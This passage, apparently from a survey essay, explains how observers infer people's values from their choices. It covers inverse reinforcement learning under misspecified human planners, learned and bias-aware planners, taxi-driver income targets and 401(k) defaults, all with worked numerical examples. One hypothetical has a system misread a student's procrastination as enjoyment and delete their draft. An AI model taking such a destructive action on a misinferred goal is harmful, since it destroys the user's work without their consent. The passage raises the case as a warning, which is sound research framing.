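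The ambiguity doesn't matter when an option is removed, as van der Laan and colleagues show. Suppose the commuter also has a train c, and the totals for trains a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0.5. Potential shaping adds the same amount to every plan from the same starting point, so c is better than b by 0.5 under every reading. If the railway cancels train a, every reading therefore predicts that she will take train c about 62% of the time, and gives the same value for how much she loses. An observer can calculate both using the logarithm of her choice probabilities as the reward, without knowing whether she cares about coffee or stations.

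This works only if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Her valuations must also not depend on the menu, but the learning experiments described earlier give some reason to think they do.

For other changes, the observer may still be able to find a range for train a's advantage. Suppose she knows only that the walk home from either station is worth between −0.25 and 0.25 points to the commuter. Across the readings that fit the commuter's choices, train a's advantage after the swap is between 0.1 and 1.9 points. Train a is still the better choice on every such reading, although the observer still doesn't know why the commuter takes it. If the walk could be worth anything from −2 to 2 points, the advantage would range from −6.2 to 8.2, and the observer couldn't tell which train is better.

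In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for quantities such as average welfare. They start from weak assumptions and add more, which gradually shrinks the range. They find that only a narrow set of counterfactuals has a single answer without extra assumptions, so most predictions about a new environment will have to be given as a range or draw on outside knowledge.

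A more common solution is to fix one reward in each state in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, which assumed that stopping was worth exactly zero, as seems reasonable for a reader who can close the app. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong one can fit past behaviour perfectly and still wrongly predict what people do after a change.

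### When the person's rule does not keep up

The guarantees from watching a person in several environments all assume that the observer knows the person's planner in each one. In most of this research, the demonstrator is a computer program that replans as soon as the dynamics change. But many people in the stock-market experiments described earlier kept using their old rule long after it had stopped paying best.

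Suppose the commuter doesn't care about coffee at all and takes train a because it goes to station L, where the walk home is nicer. After the swap she keeps taking train a out of habit, still 73% of the time. Let w be how much more she enjoys the ride on train a, and let d be how much more the walk from L is worth to her than the walk from R, after discounting. An observer who assumes that she has adjusted to the swap would reason as follows:

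- Before the swap, train a went to L, so w + d = 1.
- After the swap, train a goes to R, so w − d = 1.

The only solution is w = 1 and d = 0. The observer concludes that she loves the ride and doesn't care about the stations, but the true values are w = 0 and d = 1. If she had adjusted, she would have taken train b 73% of the time, the second equation would have been w − d = −1, and the observer would have inferred the true values. If she were halfway through adjusting and took each train equally often, the observer would get w = 0.5 and d = 0.5, and might think she had mixed feelings.

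In this case the second environment made matters worse. A careful observer who had watched only the first would have known that she couldn't separate the ride from the station, but watching both leads her to a single wrong answer.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for imperfect demonstrators, as do Villin and colleagues. Their guarantees still hold, but with an additional error that depends on how far the demonstrator's behaviour is from optimal. This is reassuring if people make small mistakes everywhere, but it doesn't help much with the commuter, who now takes the wrong train on most evenings. Recording more of those evenings won't reduce the error.

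If a person does change rules, the observer would have to know the old planner, the new one, and when the person switched.

Mathematically, a second environment is most informative when it differs greatly from the first, but that is also when a person's old rule is most likely to fit badly. A person in an unsolvable maze may keep trying the direction that usually leads to the exit, or sit down and give up, and the observer would be wrong to treat either as evidence of what she values. A more familiar environment would make her planner easier to predict but would reveal less about her rewards.

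The observer could wait for the person to adjust before recording her choices. The commuter will probably notice within a few evenings that she is at the wrong station, but the diner in canteen B gets no such feedback.

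## Does a better model of the heuristic give better values?

In most of the commuter examples, the observer knew exactly how the commuter decided, but real observers have only an approximate account of how people choose. If a nearly correct planner always led to nearly correct values, designers could make inferred values safer simply by improving their model of how people choose. There are theorems on both sides of this question, and researchers who built richer planners have had mixed results.

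### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies an observer who assumes a planner and picks the reward function that makes the person's choices most probable. The reward function depends on a number θ, such as how much coffee is worth to the commuter. Its true value is θ\*, and the observer's estimate is θ̃. *Misspecification* is a difference between the planner the observer assumes and the one the person uses. The paper measures it by the *KL divergence*, which is how much lower, on average, the log-probability of the person's choices is under the assumed planner than under the real one. It is zero if the two planners agree exactly.

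Their first theorem is discouraging for cases where people choose from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a dial. For any planner the observer assumes and any choices she records, there could be a person who differs from that planner by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and under every reward function. Even so, the squared error in the observer's estimate of that person's θ would be more than half the maximum that the range of θ allows.

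For example, suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 tend to prefer low settings, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The observer sees one choice, at the very top, and infers a θ near 1. But people with θ near 0 might be a billion times more likely to stop in a tiny interval at the top of the dial than the observer assumes. If the interval is narrow enough, they still hardly ever stop there, so the assumed planner is almost exactly right, even though it leads the observer to infer a θ near 1 for someone whose θ is near 0.

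Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the weakness has to lie exactly where the observer happened to look. Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the log-probability of any action against θ, the curve must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The expected squared error is then limited:

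expected (θ̃ − θ\*)² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. If the observer has unlimited data, the reasoning is short:

1. The observer picks θ̃ because it gives the person's choices the highest average log-probability. Since the curve bends, the average at θ\* is lower by at least (c/2)(θ̃ − θ\*)².
2. No planner can give the choices a higher average log-probability than the person's real planner does.
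3. The real planner's average exceeds the assumed planner's average at θ\* by exactly D. The drop in step 1 therefore can't be larger than D.

Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the commuter, and the observer knows only that its value is between −2 and 2. The commuter also habitually drifts towards train a's platform, which adds 0.5 to her log odds of taking train a, so she takes it 82% of the time instead of 73%. An observer who doesn't know about the habit infers that coffee is worth 1.5. Here D is about 0.021 and c is about 0.07, so the theorem limits the error to about 0.77, while the actual error is 0.5.

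The limit is less useful when preferences may be strong. If coffee could be worth anything up to 10, 2/c is more than 40,000. Someone with a very strong preference makes the same choice nearly every time, so we can learn little from her choices about how strong the preference is.

Hong and colleagues also applied the theorem to particular biases. If a person is more or less patient than the observer assumes, D is at most proportional to the difference between the actual and assumed discount factors, but the constant of proportionality is large. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the formula limits D to 50, although D cannot exceed about 22 in such a problem anyway.

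Log-concavity can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees someone go up can't tell a low θ from a high one. Heuristics can cause a worse failure. The flat-hunter in the previous section takes the cheapest flat however much she values a shorter commute. Her curve is constant, so c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

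### Why another analysis reaches the opposite conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Much of the disagreement comes from their measure of error, which is the distance described in the previous section. It compares how two reward functions rank policies and runs from 0 to 1.

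Suppose coffee is worth only 0.01 to the commuter, so she takes train a 50.25% of the time. If it were worth −0.01, she would take train a 49.75% of the time. A habit that shifts her choices by half a percentage point is enough for an observer to infer the opposite of what she wants. The squared error is 0.0004, which is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, but by Skalse and Abate's measure the error is 1, the maximum, because the two rewards rank every pair of plans in opposite order.

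Conversely, the squared error can be large when the distance is 0. If coffee is worth 1 to the commuter and the observer infers 100, the squared error is 9,801. But if coffee is all she cares about, both rewards rank her plans identically, so the distance is 0.

Getting the sign wrong hardly matters if coffee is worth so little to her, and Skalse and Abate agree that this example isn't very worrying by itself. But they prove that the problem remains even if the designer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size. Rewards that cancel out, like the station bonus and the unpleasant walk in the previous section, can make up most of that size, so the part that affects choices can still be tiny. Their proof covers every planner for which a small change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour, including the Boltzmann planner.

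Mistakes about the planner's parameters can be more serious. Suppose the walk home from station R is worth −1,000 points to the commuter, the ride on train b is worth 900, and her discount factor is 0.9. Train b is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and train a, with its coffee, is worth 1. An observer who knows the value of the walk and the coffee, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, will infer that the ride is worth 910. If a designer later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred reward, the system will calculate that train b is worth 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10 and wrongly choose it over train a.

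If the penalty for the walk were only 10 points, the same mistake would make train b look 0.1 points better than it is, which would do no harm. But if nothing limits the size of the rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, where 0.5 is the typical distance between two unrelated reward functions.

The same is true if the observer is wrong about how the person thinks the world works. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another gives -1 for the straight move and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so both explain why someone keeps stepping right. If the grid isn't slippery,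 every step right is straight and earns 1 point under the first reward but loses 1 under the second, so the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

Suppose a person walks straight across a dry floor that she wrongly believes is slippery. She may dislike moving straight and be hoping to slip diagonally. An observer who assumes she knows the floor is dry will conclude that she likes going straight. Such false beliefs are common. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events.

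Assuming the wrong β in the Boltzmann planner doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies, as Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the commuter's real β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred value is twice as large as it should be, so the best plan stays the same.

They also show that the Boltzmann assumption is safe if and only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann planner would with a reward function close to her real one. A commuter who is merely more careless than expected meets this condition. The diner in the canteen does not, because she wants health but behaves like someone who values greenness, which is a very different reward.

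The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best and that behaviour responds smoothly to θ, and they average over the data a person might produce. Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward function that could be true. They criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined, and they acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their own negative results. Hong and colleagues' theorem seems the better guide for small, haphazard errors around a roughly correct planner. Skalse and Abate's condition seems more relevant to heuristics, because someone who follows a cue can look just like someone efficiently pursuing something else.

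### Why neither result limits the loss in a new environment

Hong and colleagues bound the error in the estimate of θ, but not the value a system would lose by acting on that estimate. They explain that they can't bound this loss without knowing the new environment, because some environments have dynamics that amplify small errors.

Suppose every inferred reward is within 0.01 of the truth. Over a long future with a discount factor of 0.99, errors of 0.01 at each step add up to 1 point. A system could overvalue one plan by 1 point and undervalue a better one by 1 point, and so lose up to 2 points by choosing the wrong plan. This limit holds only if every reward is within 0.01 of the truth, including rewards in states the person never visited. A small error in θ doesn't guarantee that, because the reward may change sharply with θ.

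Skalse and Abate's distance limits regret only in an environment with the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate the distance. As explained in the previous section, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible once the dynamics change.

### The error that nobody can measure

A more basic difficulty in using Hong and colleagues' theorem is that an observer who is trying to infer the person's reward can't calculate D. D compares the person's behaviour with what the assumed planner would do given her true reward, which the observer doesn't know.

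She can measure only how well her model, with the reward she has inferred, predicts the choices. For the commuter with the platform habit, a model in which coffee is worth 1.5 and there is no habit predicts the 82% exactly, even though its values are wrong. Steinhardt and Evans warned of this danger with their example of the boring task.

A more realistic planner can make the inferred values less accurate. Suppose the commuter has the platform habit and also wrongly believes that train a is slow, which lowers her log odds of taking it by 0.5. The two biases cancel, and she takes train a 73% of the time. An observer who ignores both biases correctly infers that coffee is worth 1. If the observer then adds only the habit to the model, the inferred value falls to 0.5. The new model describes the commuter's psychology better but gives the wrong value for coffee, and both models predict her choices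 perfectly.

Hong and colleagues could measure D because they had set the rewards themselves. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, or were too impatient, and found that when D was small, the error in the inferred reward tended to be small too. They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.

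The researchers trained a program to copy the players, then blended it with a near-optimal player to make a series of increasingly human planners. The inferred location became more accurate as the assumed planner became more human. This is encouraging because the players' mistakes were real. But only one number was unknown, and each blend moved directly towards the players' actual behaviour. A designer who adds one bias at a time may not get closer to that behaviour with each step, as the commuter's cancelling biases show. The researchers also didn't use the inferred rewards in a game with different physics.

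### Adding known biases to the planner

Evans and colleagues made an early attempt to build biases into the planner in 2016. They allowed a person to have false beliefs and to discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward delayed by d steps counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. People who discount this way are inconsistent over time. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

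In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose that, with k = 1, the café is worth 16 and five steps away, while the doughnuts are worth 10 and three steps away. At the start, the café counts for 16/6 ≈ 2.7 and the doughnuts for 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnuts count for 10 and the café for only 16/3 ≈ 5.3. Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, foresees it and takes a longer route.

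Evans and colleagues wrote these planners as short programs and used Bayesian inference to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and impatience jointly from the path they took. In one case, they observed a person make two trips to the doughnut shop and one to the café. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as random noise. The model with temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, even though she had chosen it less often.

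The figure of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how likely the model initially assumed noisy choices to be. It is also hard to check, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and nobody had made these trips. They compared the model's conclusions with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, and the highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. These people were judging routes rather than choosing their own, so their agreement with the model shows that it interprets behaviour much as people do. Evans and colleagues did not test whether the inferred preferences would be a good guide in a different environment.

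Adding the wrong bias to the model can be harmful. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after many late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

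### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Their neural network took a map and a reward function and output a policy. They could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduced a person's behaviour, which gave them a planner. They could also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched the behaviour.

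In one version, they trained the planner on grid maps where they knew the rewards, then used it to infer unknown rewards on other maps. The planner therefore had to work in new surroundings, though the task was always to walk around a grid. In another version, they knew none of the rewards and assumed the person was close to optimal. All the "people" were computer programs with built-in biases. For example, some were impatient, and others overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome.

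Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit, even in the easier version where some rewards were known. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better than a flexible one. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about biases.

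### Modelling what people notice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) take that middle course in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, starting from a psychological theory. They model drivers whose heuristic is to plan using only the objects they have noticed.

In the model, the probability that a driver attends to a particular set of objects is proportional to

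exp(value of planning with those objects − number of objects + bias)

The first term favours objects that matter to the plan, such as a car in the passing lane, and the second represents mental effort. The bias covers habits of attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

The researchers simulated a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice on a grid where cars on ice slip sideways 40% of the time. They fitted standard IRL to 100 of this driver's trips. To make the problem easier, they gave the method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, in effect a liking for ice. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. Unlike in the canteen, an observer could at least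 see from the predictions that something was wrong.

With the right kind of planner, the method recovered many of the biases. Across 1,000 simulated drivers on the grid, it estimated the tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones well, but the tendency to ignore parked cars less accurately. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car, so drivers notice parked cars whatever their habits are. Banerjee and colleagues also tested 215 simulated drivers in ten road scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and recovered three other attention biases from about 12 minutes of driving per driver.

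The difficulty with parked cars would matter in a new environment. Suppose a driver loses 100 points for overlooking a car, and her bias against noticing parked cars is −50. Adding the bias to the 100 points at stake gives +50, so she nearly always notices parked cars and the bias stays hidden. If she lost only 20 points for overlooking one, the total would be −30 and she would almost never notice them. An observer who had watched her only where the penalty was high would be surprised by the change, and might think she had stopped caring about other people's cars.

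Banerjee and colleagues inferred biases from known rewards, which is the reverse of inferring values. They left it to future work to infer biases and rewards together and to test the method on human drivers. They also didn't test the inferred biases in a changed environment.

### Modelling someone who is still learning

Most of these models assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) instead considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. Its results are mathematical, with no experiments on people or simulated agents.

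The values an observer can infer depend on how the viewer learns. Suppose the observer knows only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer who guesses that her latest choice is the best one will do nearly as well as she does, but can't learn how much she values anything else. If she always watches thrillers, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. On a new service without thrillers, the observer would not know what to recommend.

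The observer can learn much more if the viewer is a Boltzmann chooser whose estimates of each genre's value gradually become correct. The observer treats each genre's share of her choices as a Boltzmann probability and takes logarithms. Suppose β = 1 and out of 100 films she watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries. The inferred values, shifted to average zero, are about 0.83 for thrillers, 0.14 for comedies and −0.96 for documentaries. Her early mistakes affect the result less as she makes more choices. If she learns at a typical rate, halving the observer's average error takes roughly four times as many choices.

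This guarantee assumes that the viewer eventually learns what she likes, and the stock-market experiments suggest that people can be slow to learn even with constant feedback. The paper mentions that one might want rewards that remain useful in a different environment, but its results don't cover such rewards.

### Better predictions from almost the same reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted the most recent of these models to real people's choices. People plan only a limited distance ahead, and that distance depends on the situation. For example, time pressure can shorten it. Standard IRL, they note, assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead.

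Their method learns one reward function and several policies that use it. In a road-crossing game, the policies add up the rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and estimate the rest. The method then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The researchers fitted it to 52 people playing the road-crossing game and 47 playing a game in which they overtook cars on a highway. They tested it on maps and traffic scenarios left out of the training data.

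| Method | Learns a reward? | Correct predictions, crossing | Correct predictions, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | Yes | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | Yes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies by situation | Yes | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | No | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| Copying people's choices | No | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling foresight clearly improved predictions over standard IRL. But plain copying predicted moves even better in both games, and on the highway a simple rule based on time to collision did as well as copying. Someone who only wanted to predict what people do in these games would not need to infer a reward.

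Switching from standard IRL to the better planner changed the learned reward only slightly more than rerunning the same method did. The rewards learned by Kim and colleagues' method and by standard IRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. When they reran their method with different random starting points, the correlations between runs were about 0.80 and 0.87, respectively.

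The training procedure helps explain this. They gave all the policies equal weight while learning the reward, and learned how foresight varies by situation only after the reward was final, so what they learned about the variation could improve the predictions but couldn't change the reward. They also tried learning everything together, but this predicted people's choices less well. A designer who cared about values might still prefer learning everything together, but accuracy in predicting choices isn't enough to decide whether that would be better.

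Kim and colleagues also looked for evidence that the inferred foresight reflects something real about people. In the crossing game, more anxious participants varied their foresight less, with a correlation of −0.30. After the researchers accounted for how well people scored, the correlation weakened to −0.23, which could easily be due to chance. The predictions carried over to new maps and traffic scenarios, but the rules of each game stayed the same. A harder test would be to change how the cars respond and see whether the learned reward still led to choices the participants would endorse.

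### What a better planner changes in the canteen

A better planner would have a different effect in the canteen. The designer at the start compared only two explanations, a love of greenness and a wish for health combined with random mistakes, and greenness fit the choices much better.

Suppose the designer now adds an explanation in which the diner wants health and uses colour as a cue for it. This fits all 100 choices just as well as the explanation that the diner wants greenness, so the designer has no reason to change her earlier view of which is more likely.

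The new model predicts the diner's choices in canteen A no better than the greenness model did, and it doesn't show what she wants. But it replaces a confident but wrong conclusion about her values with justified uncertainty, which gives the designer a reason to find out more before the system starts ordering in canteen B.

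## What do the choices of taxi drivers and pension savers reveal about their values?

Economists have studied two groups who resemble the diner in the canteen. Some taxi drivers seem to go home once they have earned a set amount, and many employees save for retirement at whatever rate their employer picked. Either habit could be a rule of thumb or reflect what the person wants.

### Drivers who stop at a target

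A New York taxi driver typically leases a cab for a 12-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps all the fares. She can stop whenever she likes. Her hourly earnings vary because some days are busier than others, so economists can observe how her hours respond. They summarise the response as an *elasticity*, roughly the percentage change in hours when hourly earnings rise by 1%.

Standard economic theory predicts a positive elasticity on an unusually good day, because an hour's work pays more than usual and one day's extra income barely changes the driver's lifetime wealth. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues reported negative elasticities in 1997. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, describes their three samples. The two larger ones, with 1,044 and 712 shifts, gave elasticities between about −0.9 and −1.3 after a correction for errors in the recorded hours. The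 smallest, with 70 shifts by 13 drivers, gave no clear result.

We would expect an elasticity of −1 from a driver who stops once she has earned a fixed amount that day. If her target is T and she earns W an hour, she works T/W hours. With a target of $270, she works nine hours on a day that pays $30 an hour and six on a day that pays $45.

Suppose an observer of those two days assumes that the driver decides hour by hour whether she values the pay more than rest. On the $30 day she worked a ninth hour, so an hour of rest was worth less than $30 to her by then. On the $45 day she turned down a seventh hour, so rest was worth more than $45 to her, although she had done less work. The observer can reconcile these choices only by concluding that extra money is worth much less to her once she has earned $270 that day.

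Another observer assumes that she values money and rest in the ordinary way and uses the target as a rule of thumb for when to stop. This observer thinks she made a mistake, because she earned $540 in 15 hours over the two days and would have earned $562.50 by driving seven and a half hours on each.

The first observer treats the target as part of the driver's reward function, while the second treats it as part of her planner. A scheduling system built by the first would send her home when she reaches $270, but one built by the second would keep her out longer on busy days.

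A target may also have a use that neither observer has considered. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom treated the cash they needed that day as their target. The work is exhausting, and Dupas and Robinson conjecture that drivers use the target as a personal rule to keep themselves from quitting too early. If so, a system that persuaded drivers to drop their targets could leave them short of money on slow days.

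### Do drivers have targets at all?

Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing income by hours, so errors in the recorded hours can make the elasticity look negative even when it isn't. Suppose a driver always earns $270 in nine hours, but one sheet lists eight hours and another lists ten. The eight-hour shift seems to pay $33.75 an hour and the ten-hour shift $27, as if she worked less when the pay was better.

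Camerer and colleagues knew about this problem and replaced each driver's hourly earnings with an estimate based on what other drivers earned that day. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) describes Farber's objection that some things affect every driver on the same day. If many drivers want to be home early one evening, for example, shifts will be short, and those still out will have less competition and earn more.

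Farber therefore looked at whether a driver stopped after each trip. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he found that stopping depended mainly on how many hours the driver had worked, with no statistically clear effect of income. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he found some sign of an income target, but it varied a lot from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Crawford and Meng, in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They found that the data fit a model in which drivers have targets for both hours and income, based on what the drivers expected that day.

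Farber later used much larger electronic records, covering 5,047,343 shifts by 8,802 drivers between 2009 and 2013. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of −0.10, but using other drivers' earnings, much as Camerer and colleagues had done, gave +0.59. The elasticity was +0.38 even on days when average earnings were within 2% of what drivers could have expected, which is when a target should matter most. Farber's own objection to this method applies here too, although he controlled for the season, the day of the week and major holidays.

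In the same records, Farber found about 7% fewer taxis on the street in rainy hours, but hourly earnings were no higher than usual. Drivers had passengers for more of each hour, but slower traffic cancelled the gain. This casts doubt on the popular explanation that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers reach their targets sooner and go home. Farber thinks some drivers stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant. If he is right, the popular explanation mistakes an ordinary dislike of driving in the rain for a rule of thumb.

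Thakral and Tô found that taxi drivers' decisions to stop work depend on their income, but mostly on recent income. They analysed 5.8 million shifts from 2013. After eight and a half hours of work, a driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. An extra 10% in earnings that day, about $26, raised this to about 13.6%. If the extra $26 came in the eighth hour, the chance rose to about 14.6%, but if it came in the first few hours, it made little or no difference.

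A fixed target can't explain this pattern, because $26 brings the driver equally close to it no matter when she earns the money. Thakral and Tô suggest that the target moves. In their model, it adjusts by about 40% of any surprise in earnings within an hour and 90% within four hours. A driver who unexpectedly earns $26 is therefore about $16 ahead of her target an hour later, but less than $3 ahead after four hours.

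Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, show that drivers could be more likely to stop after earning more even if they have no income target. Suppose a driver is tired on half her shifts. When tired, she goes home as soon as business is slow. When rested, she keeps driving even if it is slow. If the first two hours are both slow, she ends her tired shifts in the first hour, so only rested shifts remain in the second and she ends none of them. If the first hour is busy and the second is slow, she is still working all her shifts when business slows, and she ends the tired half then. She is therefore more likely to stop in a slow second hour if she earned more in the first, even though she never thinks about her total.

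Bessone and Pugliese tested this with 452 data-entry workers in Chennai, India, whose pay per item switched at random between a high and a low rate during the day. Using the usual method, they found strong signs of targets, especially for recent earnings. The signs disappeared when they compared only workers who had just worked through a period at the low rate, which makes workers similarly willing to work regardless of their earlier earnings.

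This correction can't measure the effect of earnings in the latest period, where Thakral and Tô found the largest effect. But on some days the workers had a large incentive to stop at exactly five o'clock, so early departures could hardly distort the comparison. Higher earnings on those days didn't make them work less hard or take longer breaks. This is good evidence against targets in that office, but weaker evidence about taxi drivers, who may be different.

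If drivers do react to recent earnings, comparing new and experienced drivers might help show whether the reaction is a mistake. Farber found that new drivers' elasticity rose from about 0.3 in their second week to about 0.7 by their third year. This was not mainly because less responsive drivers quit, so drivers seem to have learned to take advantage of good days. However, Thakral and Tô found that new drivers reacted to recent earnings no more strongly than experienced ones. The reaction may therefore reflect something drivers care about, or it may be a mistake that experience doesn't correct, as it didn't for many participants in the stock-market experiments.

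### What each reading predicts when fares rise

Suppose a driver normally works nine hours at $30 an hour, and her hourly earnings rise by 10%. The table shows how long she would work under three interpretations of her behaviour. The interpretation in which she has no target uses Farber's elasticity of 0.59.

| Reading | One unexpectedly good day | A permanent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target of $270 | 8.2 hours | 8.2 hours |
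| No target | 9.5 hours | Could be longer or shorter |
| Target equal to expected earnings | 8.2 hours or slightly more | Same as with no target, once she expects the higher pay |

The prediction for a driver with no target is unclear because a permanent rise has two effects. Each hour pays more, which is a reason to work longer, but she is also richer for life and may want more time off. Farber cites a study by Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller of New York's fare increases in 1996 and 2004, which found an elasticity of −0.2. At that elasticity, this driver would work about 8.8 hours. The finding counts against the view that most drivers have a fixed target, but it fits both of the other readings.

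The reason for her target also matters. She will raise it when fares rise if $270 is what she expects to earn, but she may keep it if $270 is what she needs for rent and food, as for many of the Kenyan drivers. An observer who had watched her only at the old fares might have seen the same stopping times in either case.

### The same employees under opposite defaults

A 401(k) is an American retirement plan in which an employee saves part of her pay, often with a matching contribution from her employer. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large company that switched from requiring employees to sign up for its plan to enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. The plan's economic features stayed the same.

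Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of them also kept both the company's default contribution rate and its default investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked.

An observer who ignored the default would conclude that the company had started hiring people with different values. Suppose that 40 out of 100 employees join when they have to sign up, and 85 out of 100 similar employees stay in when they have to opt out. (These figures are invented, but the jump is of the kind Madrian and Shea found.) Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the value of joining is the log odds of being in the plan:

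- For the first group, ln(40/60) ≈ −0.41, so they seem to dislike saving.
- For the second group, ln(85/15) ≈ 1.73, so they seem to like it a good deal.

If both groups have the same values, the observer can add a pull d towards the default. If v is the value of joining, then v − d = −0.41 and v + d = 1.73, so v ≈ 0.66 and d ≈ 1.07. Employees now seem mildly in favour of saving, and about 66% would join if there were no default.

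But this assumes that the default pulls equally hard in both directions. Signing up may mean choosing a rate and a fund, while opting out may only take ticking a box. If staying out has a pull of a and staying in has a pull of b, the equations become v − a = −0.41 and v + b = 1.73. If neither a nor b is negative, v can be anything from −0.41 to 1.73. So even after seeing both defaults, the observer can't tell whether the typical employee wants to save. Data on more employees would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't narrow this range much.

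### Why people stay matters more than how many stay

Madrian and Shea thought that employees kept the default partly out of inertia and partly because they took it as investment advice. These explanations have different implications for an employer who wants to choose a good default.

For example, suppose three employees would be best off saving 4%, 7% and 10% of their pay. Each percentage point away from her best rate costs an employee $100. Filling in the form to change her rate seems like $350 worth of trouble, so she does it only if she would gain more than that. If the default is 7%, the first and third employees each lose $300 by keeping it, so neither fills in the form. If the default is zero, the three would lose $400, $700 and $1,000 by keeping it, so all of them fill in the form.

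| Total loss to the three employees | Default of 7% | Default of zero |
|---|---|---|
| The form really costs $350 of time and effort | $600 | $1,050 |
| The form really costs $10, and they put it off | $600 | $30 |

The employees behave identically in both rows, but the better default is 7% in the first and zero in the second. So an employer could know exactly how many people would stay at every possible default and still not know which one to choose. If employees stay because they trust the employer's advice, the best default depends instead on which rate would be good advice for them.

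Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that almost any default contribution rate could be best, depending on the theory of behaviour and on which choices count as evidence of an employee's welfare. They still found reasonably robust arguments for setting the default at either zero or the highest rate that the employer matches, and they identified the kinds of evidence that would help decide between the two.

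### How long does the effect of a default last?

Early estimates of automatic enrolment's effect mostly covered the period soon after people joined. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied later outcomes in nine companies' plans and estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving in the long run by 0.6% of income. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* gives the earlier figure as 2.2%.

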